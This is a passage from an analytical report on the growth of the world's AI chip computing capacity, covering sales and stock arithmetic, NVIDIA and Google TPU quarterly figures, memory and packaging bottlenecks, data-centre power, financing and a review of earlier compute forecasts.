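In 2025 the stock grew 3.0-fold and yearly installations only 2.7-fold. The stock can't keep outgrowing sales for long. If the stock grows by a factor G in one year, that year's chips make up 1 − 1/G of the stock at the end of it. If sales then grow by a factor g, the next year's chips add g times that share, so:

stock growth next year = 1 + g × (1 − 1/G)

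When G is 3 and g is 2.5, the stock grows 1 + 2.5 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67-fold the next year. The table continues this calculation with g held constant, ignoring retirements and setting the stock at the end of 2024 to 1. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Year | Chips sold in the year | Stock at the end | Stock growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 3.00-fold |
| 2026 | 5 | 8 | 2.67-fold |
| 2027 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.56-fold |
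| 2028 | 31.25 | 51.75 | 2.52-fold |

Starting from 20 million H100e, this gives 53 million at the end of 2026. The report's earlier projection of 49 million is lower because it starts from a rounded figure of 4 million for the last quarter of 2025.

The stock also keeps growing quickly for a while after sales level off. If sales had stayed at their 2025 level, the stock would still have grown 1.67-fold in 2026 and 1.4-fold in 2027.

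The same formula can be used to estimate sales growth from growth in the stock. Epoch AI's January figures, with Amazon's chips reduced to match the company's later disclosure, add up to 3.5 million H100e sold by June 2024 and 12.2 million by June 2025, a 3.5-fold increase. If the capacity sold in the next twelve months had been 2.5 times that sold in the previous twelve, the stock would have grown 2.8-fold by June 2026. Epoch AI's figure is 2.6-fold, which implies that sales grew only 2.2- to 2.3-fold (own arithmetic).

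This is weak evidence that growth is slowing, because it compares January data with a rounded November figure, and Epoch AI updated its sales data in between.

### More chips or better chips?

Capacity grows when makers sell more chips and when each chip performs better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of over 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025, found that the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so the systems' total performance grew about 2.5-fold a year.

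From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, sales growth came almost entirely from better chips. We calculated the table from Epoch AI's January data and left out Amazon because of the later correction.

| Maker | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Capacity sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 0.97-fold | 2.9-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Google | 1.4-fold | 3.1-fold | 4.4-fold |
| AMD | 0.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
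| Huawei | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.9-fold |
| All four | 1.1-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold |

NVIDIA sold slightly fewer chips than a year earlier, but their combined computing capacity was almost three times as large. Part of the decline came from the H20, the weakened chip for China, whose sales fell from 274,000 to 17,000. Including Amazon's uncorrected figures raises growth in chip numbers to 1.2-fold but leaves capacity growth at 2.9-fold. The Huawei row deserves little weight because Epoch AI spreads its yearly Huawei estimates evenly over the quarters.

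Chips have improved partly by getting bigger, however, since a Blackwell chip has two processor dies and an H100 has one. NVIDIA sold 1.07 million dies in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.92 million a year later, 1.8 times as many, while the capacity of each die rose 1.6-fold (own arithmetic). Counted this way, the split between more dies and better dies is close to the split between more chips and better chips in the supercomputer study. NVIDIA's suppliers also had to make far more silicon, even though the number of chips barely changed.

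The switch to two dies can raise the average capacity per chip only once. Epoch AI counts both the B200 and the newer B300 as 2.5 H100e, so after NVIDIA had moved nearly all its sales to Blackwell in late 2025, it could increase its 8-bit capacity only by selling more chips until the next generation arrived.

### The latest quarters and the signs of slowing

That next generation, Rubin, began selling in the second half of 2026. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Rubin reportedly brought in nearly $20 billion of this, almost twice the $11 billion that Blackwell brought in during the quarter to January 2025.

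These figures are relevant to whether growth has slowed further since 2024, a question Epoch AI left open in October. It found some evidence of a slowdown, but the effect was not statistically significant. It suggested that any slowdown might be a lull between chip generations, because NVIDIA had not recognised any Rubin revenue by the end of July.

Rubin's start fits that explanation, but NVIDIA's revenue doesn't show that growth has returned to 2.5-fold. Excluding Rubin, NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose from about $51 billion to $88 billion, or 1.7-fold. Assuming steady prices, a dollar spent on Blackwell bought no more 8-bit capacity than a year earlier, so Blackwell capacity also grew about 1.7-fold. Total growth depends on how much capacity per dollar Rubin provides (own arithmetic).

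| Rubin's 8-bit capacity per dollar, compared with Blackwell | Growth in the capacity NVIDIA sold |
|---|---|
| The same | 2.1-fold |
| 1.3 times | 2.2-fold |
| 2 times | 2.5-fold |

The earlier estimate of 2.6-fold growth applied the usual 30% yearly improvement to all of NVIDIA's sales. Applying it only to Rubin gives 2.2-fold growth. Both calculations assume that networking's share of revenue stayed the same. Falling Blackwell prices would raise all three results.

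Growth looks stronger for Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's estimate of about 800,000 chips from Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026, with 2 million H100e, implies about 485,000 chips and 1 million H100e in the second quarter. If computing capacity doubled every quarter, it would grow 16-fold in a year, so this increase clearly reflects a jump between chip generations. Broadcom's chief executive said the company had delivered TPUv7 chips in high volume to both Anthropic and Google and had begun shipping the next model, the TPU v8i, according to Constellation Research.

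"Third quarter" probably means May to early August, because Broadcom's third financial quarter ended in early August and Epoch AI published its estimate before Broadcom reported any later results. It could also mean the calendar quarter, so the table compares the estimate with the January data on both readings (own arithmetic).

| Reading of "third quarter 2026" | Number of TPUs, compared with a year earlier | Capacity, compared with a year earlier |
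|---|---|---|
| May to early August | 1.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| July to September | 1.0-fold | 2.5-fold |

Under either interpretation, Google received barely more TPUs than a year earlier, and the growth came from more powerful chips. In the second quarter of 2026, it received fewer chips than a year earlier, and capacity had grown only 1.6-fold to 2-fold.

Broadcom's AI chip revenue grew faster than its TPU shipments. It rose 221%, and six customers accounted for most of the increase, according to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*. The TPU estimate leaves out chips that Broadcom makes for other companies, such as OpenAI's first accelerator, which bring in some of that revenue. Broadcom's figures will also cover less of Google's TPU supply in future, because MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is working on another version of the new TPU.

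If NVIDIA's sales grew 2.2-fold to 2.5-fold from 2.4 million H100e a year earlier, the combined total for NVIDIA and Google rose from 3.2 million to between 7.2 and 7.9 million H100e. That is a 2.3-fold to 2.5-fold increase, although the two companies' quarters don't line up exactly (own arithmetic). The latest results therefore fit either steady growth at Epoch AI's rate or a mild slowdown, but rule out a sharp one. The quarter to January 2027 will be more informative, because Rubin should make up a larger share of NVIDIA's sales.

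### Why inference capacity grew faster

All of these rates use peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index uses a measure closer to one kind of real work. On that measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.6-fold in 8-bit terms. The most detailed account is a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), which gives a 90% range of 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold.

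The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the users are software agents. An agent works through a long task in small steps, and each step requires the full history of the task. The index assumes that each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to a context of 262,000 tokens that the system has already processed and stored. The estimate depends on computing speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic.

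The GB300, a B300 chip sold together with an NVIDIA main processor, comes out at eight times the H200. None of the chip's own specifications improved by quite that much, but NVIDIA's fastest links can connect nine times as many GB300s together as H200s.

| | H200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit rate, in H100e | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fastest listed dense rate (trillions per second) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 7.6 |
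| Memory | 141 GB | 288 GB | 2.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 1.7 |
| Chips joined by the fastest links | 8 | 72 | 9 |
| Inference Performance Index | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The links between chips matter because a large model takes up so much memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs 0.8 TB at 4 bits per parameter. Eight H200s have 1.13 TB of memory in total, so one copy of the model leaves about 41 GB per chip for stored contexts. The 72 chips in a GB300 rack have 20.7 TB and can also share one copy, which leaves 277 GB per chip, nearly seven times as much (own arithmetic). NVIDIA likewise describes the rack's links as a way for every GPU to share parameters and stored context quickly. Operators can also spread a model over several H200 servers, but the connections between servers are slower.

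The index grew quickly because the mix of chips was shifting from older models to Blackwell. Blackwell chips made up about 28% of all 8-bit capacity in mid-2025 (own arithmetic) and 50% a year later. By then they supplied 73% of the inference capacity. The B300 and GB300 accounted for 47 percentage points of that, and the B200 and GB200 for 26. The TPUv7, which Google had not begun to receive in mid-2025, supplied about 14%.

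Epoch AI expects the index to grow more slowly from here. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, compared with 4.6-fold growth in the stock. Here too, the stock's growth will fall towards that of sales. If inference capacity sold kept growing 3.3-fold, the stock would grow about 3.6-fold in the year to mid-2027 (own arithmetic). The next chip, Rubin, is also a smaller improvement. In Epoch AI's model, it has 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300, which has eight times that of an H200.

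The index estimates throughput from the hardware and doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. The growth rate would be unaffected if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but 4.6-fold is too high if newer chips fall further short because engineers have had less time to write software for them.

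NVIDIA claims much larger gains. For agent work, it says the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. By comparison, Epoch AI's eightfold gain per chip is only about fourfold per watt (own arithmetic), because a GB300 is rated at twice the power of an H200. The Kimi K3 comparison especially favours the GB300 because the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 TB at 4 bits, more than eight H200s can hold. NVIDIA also claims that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, at one particular speed per user. These "up to" figures describe the most favourable case, but an estimate of the world's capacity needs the typical one.

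The 8-bit growth rate is the better guide to training and to comparisons with earlier years, while the index is the better guide to how many agents the world's chips could run. Growth for a workload with short prompts and a small model would probably fall between the two.

### The largest data centres

Computing capacity at the largest single site has grown somewhat faster than the total. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that this record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The table shows most of the record holders. The last three rows are projections made in June.

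| Date | Site | Owner | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
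| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |

Colossus 2 took the record and still held it in November. At 1.1 million H100e, it would have accounted for about 3.5% of AI capacity sold by mid-2026, compared with a little over 2% for Colossus 1 in September 2024 (own arithmetic).

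Power at the record sites has grown more slowly than computing capacity, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity per watt at these sites therefore grew about 1.4-fold a year (own arithmetic, 3.3 divided by 2.3). Newer chips roughly explain this gain. A B200 with its share of the server has 1.7 times the capacity per watt of an H100, and it came out about two years later.

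If companies build as planned, these records will grow more slowly. They would rise from 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months, while the seven-month trend would lead to 6.5 million (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's list has no new record between July 2026 and October 2027, although Epoch AI expects several other sites to reach about 1 million H100e by the end of 2026. The list could be wrong in either direction, because companies can add chips to sites faster than they announced, and construction often runs late.

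Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images and building permits. By September 2026 its database covered 86 sites, which held about 44% of the world's AI capacity. The database is unlikely to be missing a site larger than the largest one it covers, since the biggest data centres are the easiest to see from above.

Computing capacity has also grown faster than the total at the companies that rent the most of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in computing spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Spending is a less reliable guide to capacity than usual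 this year because the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% by May.

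## What limits the growth, and how much capacity is forecast?

Memory shortages limit how many AI chips companies can make in late 2026, and advanced packaging is nearly as scarce. Processor wafers are easier to get. Electricity and buildings will probably matter more from 2028. The best-known forecast, from April 2025, is that the world's AI capacity will reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, and it still looks about right.

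### From silicon wafer to finished chip

Nearly all AI chips, apart from Huawei's, go through the same steps:

1. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processor dies on round silicon wafers. It prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces.
2. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack memory chips to make HBM.
3. TSMC joins the dies and the HBM in one package, using a process called CoWoS.
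4. Server makers build the packages into machines, and data-centre operators install them.

AI chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest step. To find that step, Epoch AI compared how much of each part four designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD) used in 2024 and 2025 with the world's supply.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of each part differently. For processor wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue by an assumed price. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, the most advanced type, in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the market, so the world total was about 445,000. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share.

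To estimate demand, Epoch AI starts from its chip sales figures and moves them back in time. A chip uses its memory and packaging about eight weeks before its maker sells it, and its dies about ten weeks before. Epoch AI also adds chips that used up parts but brought in no revenue, such as the roughly 700,000 H200s that NVIDIA reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025. It then converts chips into parts. For packaging, the formula is:

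CoWoS wafers used = chips made ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

| Part | Four designers' share of world supply, 2025 | NVIDIA's share, 2024 | NVIDIA's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers (3–5 nanometres) | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| HBM, by value | 90% | 46% | 69% |

Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory limited output in 2025, while processor dies did not. The four designers could have doubled their use of processor wafers by taking another tenth of the world's supply, but there was not enough packaging or HBM for them to double their use of those too.

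The tightest constraint shifted from CoWoS packaging to HBM memory during 2025. The four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the start of the year, then 83–86% after TSMC added lines. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because newer chips need much more of it. A B300 has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB in an H100.

The quarterly shares are less reliable than the yearly ones, because the 97% depends heavily on how Epoch AI interprets the stocks of parts and unfinished chips in NVIDIA's accounts. The yearly figures match outside estimates well, at least for NVIDIA. TrendForce, a market-research firm, puts NVIDIA's share of the HBM market in 2025 at 68%, and JP Morgan estimates that NVIDIA used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. A shorter Epoch AI analysis, which assumes a 16-week delay for dies,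 reaches the same conclusion with slightly higher shares of over 90% for both packaging and HBM and about 12% for dies.

### Packaging and memory in 2026

Packaging capacity is still growing, but more slowly than before. Analysts expect TSMC's CoWoS lines to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000–75,000 a year earlier. By Epoch AI's straight-line method, that allows about 1 million wafers in 2026, 1.6 times as many as in 2025. The year before, capacity had doubled. If a wafer of new chips also has about 35% more computing capacity than a year earlier, the computing capacity sold could grow about 2.1-fold. The projected total of 49 million H100e at the end of 2026 requires 2.2-fold growth, slightly more than this estimate allows (own arithmetic).

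Enverus, an energy data company, named advanced packaging as the main near-term bottleneck in June 2026. NVIDIA's purchases suggest that memory supply has since tightened. Its supply commitments, meaning parts and factory capacity it has promised to buy, rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. NVIDIA attributes the latest rise mainly to multiyear memory purchases. Memory already made up $160 billion of the July total, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports.

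NVIDIA also has more ways around a packaging shortage than an HBM shortage. It has agreements with other packaging companies, including SPIL and Amkor, while only three companies make nearly all HBM. One of them, Micron, had sold more than 75% of next year's output by September, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026).

NVIDIA, the biggest buyer, also gets the best price. SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge NVIDIA $3.00–3.30 per gigabit for the newest type of HBM in 2027, while AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google would pay $3.70–4.10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. For a chip with 288 GB of HBM, that is about $7,300 for NVIDIA and $9,000 for the others (own arithmetic). HBM already made up 60% of the $52 billion that the four designers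 spent on parts in 2025.

Memory could limit growth for longer than packaging, because each generation of chips uses more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips sold has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than their 8-bit computing capacity.

### Why phones and PCs cost more

The companies that make HBM also make memory for phones, PCs and game consoles, so giving more factory space to HBM leaves less for those products. One B300 holds as much memory as 36 phones with 8 GB each, and HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte than phone memory.

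Phone makers can't easily outbid AI companies for that space. NVIDIA earns about $130–170 per gigabyte of memory in a B300, at Epoch AI's assumed price for the chip. A $300 phone with 8 GB brings in less than $40 per gigabyte (own arithmetic).

In April, TechInsights therefore cut its forecast of 2026 smartphone sales to 1.10 billion, 6% below the 2025 figure. Counterpoint's forecast is slightly lower, at 1.08 billion. Full-year results are not due until early 2027, but the unusual fall in graphics card shipments in the third quarter already shows the effect of higher prices.

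TechInsights expects phone sales to recover modestly in 2027 and reach 1.24 billion by 2031. But the recovery could easily come later. NVIDIA's multiyear memory orders have more than doubled since that forecast, so memory for phones will probably stay expensive through 2027.

The shortage will slow the spread of phones and PCs with enough memory to run larger AI models, though it should hardly change the number of phones in use.

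### Power and buildings

AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York state, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's role in AI, puts the figure at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

New chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, but companies buy so many more of them that total power use keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that the power drawn per dollar spent on AI chips has stayed roughly flat, so power demand from new chips grows about as fast as spending on them.

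Companies are likely to buy 29 million H100e in 2026. If all of it were as efficient as a B200 with its share of the server, it would need about 24 gigawatts (own arithmetic), plus power for cooling. These chips could nearly double the world's AI power capacity, though many of them will not start running until 2027.

So far the largest buyers seem to have sites ready. NVIDIA says its hyperscale customers put their first Rubin systems into operation in about a month, twice as fast as with the previous generation. They could not have done so without enough powered buildings. Companies that have less money or started planning later may well not have sites ready.

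Lead times matter more for later years. Epoch AI finds that developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. Europe 2031 forecasts that large data centres in Europe will take several years even in optimistic cases, and describes old industrial sites as promising because some already have gigawatt-scale grid connections. A site that should open in 2028 needs land and a power supply soon.

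NVIDIA has begun to help finance such sites. In August it agreed to guarantee leases on nine buildings in Ohio, totalling 4.25 gigawatts, which OpenAI will rent for 20 years. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that NVIDIA could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI stopped paying. Each guarantee starts when its building opens, the first in NVIDIA's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said that land, power and building shells would be a priority in future financing deals. NVIDIA would have little reason to take this risk unless it expected a shortage of places to put its chips.

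The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects electricity use by AI data centres to triple in the coming years. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA says that investment is booming but bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely.

### Money

The five largest hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Their spending is on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

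In June, Epoch AI projected that such spending would overtake the cash from the companies' operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. In August, it used Anthropic as a test case and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI developers. Demand gives lenders some reassurance. Two Epoch AI researchers estimate that demand for AI output, measured in tokens, is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, although they warn that the two are hard to compare.

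Growth could reach a limit later, once AI developers have used up the rest of the industry's chips. For them to keep quadrupling their capacity after that, total AI investment would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI estimates that this investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It thinks such growth in investment would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

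NVIDIA's orders give a more concrete guide to 2027 and 2028. Its 2028 financial year covers most of calendar 2027.

| NVIDIA's financial year | Approximate dates | Supplies it has promised to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 (remainder) | November 2026 to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | from February 2029 | $26 billion |

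In August NVIDIA forecast that its revenue would grow 70% in the 2028 financial year, and in November it raised this to 75%. According to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), analysts had expected about $570 billion, a rise of 44%. Those figures imply revenue of about $400 billion in the current year, so 75% growth would bring it to about $700 billion in the next. NVIDIA expects a gross margin of 72–73%, so its production costs would be about $190 billion. The $203 billion of supplies is therefore roughly everything it needs to meet its forecast (own arithmetic).

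The $92 billion for the following year would support only about $330 billion of revenue at the same margin. NVIDIA has therefore secured far less of its supply for 2028 than for 2027, but it will keep placing orders, so the gap doesn't mean that it expects sales to halve.

If revenue grows 75% and the computing capacity a dollar buys rises by the usual 30% a year, NVIDIA would sell about 2.3 times as much capacity in 2027 as in 2026. But the company plans to charge more from its 2028 financial year to cover the cost of memory and other parts. If higher prices cancelled out the whole 30% gain, it would sell 1.75 times as much (own arithmetic).

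The orders are also a risk for NVIDIA. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, reportedly told senior managers in August that he was worried about how much NVIDIA had promised to buy while cloud companies were turning to other chips. If demand fell short, suppliers would keep producing for a while and NVIDIA would have to take the parts anyway. It would probably cut its prices rather than stockpile the parts.

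### How the AI 2027 forecast has done

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) forecast that AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. This growth combined two yearly rates: chips would do 1.35 times as much computing per unit of silicon area, and makers would produce 1.65 times as much silicon area. Dean expected packaging and HBM to determine how fast silicon area grew. He expected factory capacity to double each year, but harder manufacturing to cancel part of the gain.

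The table compares his year-end totals, in millions of H100e, with those from Epoch AI's sales data. The 2023 figure in the last column covers only NVIDIA and Google chips sold since the start of 2022, so it is slightly too low.

| End of | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 (estimate at the time) | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 8.5 (estimate at the time) | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 49 (projected) |
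| 2027 | 100 | – |

Dean overestimated the starting stock and underestimated the growth, and the two errors largely cancelled out. His figure for March 2025 was close to the roughly 9 million in Epoch AI's data. He expected the stock to roughly double during 2025, but it tripled. It would have to grow only about 2.0-fold in 2027, from 49 million at the end of 2026, to reach his 100 million.

NVIDIA's own forecast implies a similar total. If the whole industry grew at the same rate as NVIDIA, companies would sell 51–66 million H100e in 2027, which would bring the total to 100–115 million (own arithmetic).

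Dean was also right about which parts would be scarce. His largest error was on power. He forecast that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts in 2025, while Europe 2031 gives 30 gigawatts for the start of 2026. He assumed 750 watts per H100e, but 30 gigawatts spread over 20 million H100e is 1,500 watts each (own arithmetic). Part of the gap could arise because he left out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, which use more power for the same amount of computing.

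In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that computing capacity had grown mostly on pace with its AI 2027 scenario, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Across all its measurable predictions, progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Total computing capacity was therefore one of the easier things to forecast, probably because factories announce their expansion plans years ahead.

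### An older forecast, from 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI researchers concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. They estimated that chip makers could supply about 100 million H100e for training on that scale, with a range of 20 to 400 million.

Their estimates of existing capacity were very uncertain. Dean cites their ranges for the start of 2024, which were 150,000 to 600,000 H100e each for Meta and Microsoft and 400,000 to 1.4 million each for Google and Amazon, or 1.1 to 4.0 million in total. Epoch AI's later sales data show only 1.6 million sold to all customers in the two years before 2024, which suggests that the true total was near the bottom of the range.

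The 2030 supply estimate has held up better. If the world's total grew only 1.7-fold a year from the end of 2026, it would still reach about 400 million H100e by the end of 2030, and a developer with a quarter of that would have 100 million (own arithmetic). This does not show whether anyone would spend that much on one training run.

### The newest forecasts

Recent forecasts mostly measure capacity in gigawatts. They agree that growth will slow but disagree about how much.

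| Forecast | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Total AI capacity in 2030 | 435 GW |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 update | Total AI capacity in 2030 | 300 GW |
| Europe 2031 | Total AI capacity in 2031 | about 370 GW |
| Enverus | AI chips produced during 2030 | 25 GW (range 18–35 GW) |
| IEA | Electricity use by AI data centres | triples in the coming years |

The AI Futures Project has cut its 2030 figure by almost a third. The new figure appears in an earlier version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. *Compute Forecast* extends it by a year with a curve that flattens over time, and projects that growth in gigawatts will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only a limited number of EUV machines.

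To check that limit, they use chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that about 700 EUV machines will be in use by 2031. They calculate that these machines could produce 780–870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards if used for nothing else. Growing from 30 to 370 gigawatts would take about 40–44% of that output (own arithmetic).

Enverus expects AI to use a smaller share, rising from 20–25% of the world's EUV work in 2025 to about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the same machines would add only about 235–260 gigawatts, and the total in 2031 would be under 300 gigawatts (own arithmetic). The two forecasts differ mainly in how much chip-making capacity they assume AI companies can take from phones, PCs and ordinary servers. AI companies have already outbid other buyers for memory when supply was short.

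Enverus's figure for 2030 also looks low next to the 73 gigawatts that Europe 2031 would add between 2030 and 2031. If Enverus counts only the chips' own power, the total for data centres would be about twice as much, or 50 gigawatts, which would close about half the gap.

The IEA's outlook implies slower growth than either. If the tripling took five years, electricity use would grow about 1.25-fold a year. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, computing capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year (own arithmetic).

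### A range for the end of 2028

The table applies three growth rates to the projected total of 49 million H100e at the end of 2026 (own arithmetic). The power column excludes cooling and assumes that new chips need 0.84 kilowatts per H100e in 2026, with energy efficiency improving by 40% a year.

| Growth in the total | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Power for chips added in 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
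| 1.7-fold a year | 83 million H100e | 142 million | about 45 GW |
| 2.5-fold a year | 123 million | 306 million | about 120 GW |
| 3.3-fold a year | 162 million | 534 million | about 225 GW |

The starting total could be anywhere from 42 to 57 million, which would lower every figure by up to 14% or raise it by up to 16%, but the growth rate affects the figures far more.

The slowest case is close to no growth in sales. If makers kept selling 10 million H100e a quarter, their projected rate for the end of 2026, the total would reach 129 million by the end of 2028. NVIDIA's orders for 2027 make such a sudden halt in growth unlikely, but a fall in demand during 2028 could still produce a similar total.

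The fastest case would require companies to sell almost four times as much capacity in 2027 as in 2026. Packaging capacity is growing only about 1.6-fold in 2026, and memory makers have already sold most of next year's output. The chips would also need about 225 gigawatts of power within two years, enough for more than 50 sites the size of OpenAI's in Ohio.

The 2.5-fold case matches the recent trend, but NVIDIA's forecast implies slightly slower growth in 2027, about 2.0- to 2.3-fold. If growth in 2028 matched 2027, the total would reach 200 to 270 million H100e by the end of that year.

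## What does the growth mean for the cost and capability of AI?

AI chips do about 50% more computation per dollar each year, and the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen much faster. Renting a chip still became more expensive in 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. AI models have improved as capacity has grown, but the largest known training run did not produce a clearly better model. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from capacity rather than better methods.

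### Four prices

| What the buyer pays for | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's top AI chip | 5.5 times as expensive, after inflation | 2016 to 2025 |
| One operation at peak speed | about a third cheaper each year | since 2023 |
| An hour of an H100, on a one-year contract | 38% more expensive | October 2025 to March 2026 |
| A fixed score on an AI test | five to ten times cheaper each year | up to 2025 |

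Chips are becoming more expensive because makers put more silicon and memory into each one, but each operation is becoming cheaper because chip speed is rising faster than chip price. Rental prices depend on current demand for chips. The price of reaching a given benchmark score also depends on how much computation a model needs to reach it.

### Operations per dollar

According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars as the P100, NVIDIA's top chip in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, an average increase of 49% a year over nine years (our calculation).

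Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same 49% for the average dollar spent on AI chips since 2023. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell.

Epoch AI's usual long-run figure for growth in computing power per dollar is about 30% a year, but the higher figure of 49% fits recent sales better. Epoch AI reports that hyperscalers' capital spending grows about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, the yearly growth factor for the capacity sold, while 1.7 × 1.3 gives only 2.2 (own arithmetic).

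Some chips provide much more computing power per dollar than the average. Google's TPU v6e provides 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). NVIDIA's B300 provides about 0.9 trillion at 8 bits if it costs $43,500, the middle of Epoch AI's price range (own arithmetic). Epoch AI attributes the difference to NVIDIA's high profit margin. Google pays much closer to the cost of production, and other companies can't get such a price from NVIDIA.

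### Renting a chip

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent or rent out GPUs. The ranges below, from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, cover the middle half of prices for a one-year H100 contract, in dollars per hour. We calculated the midpoints.

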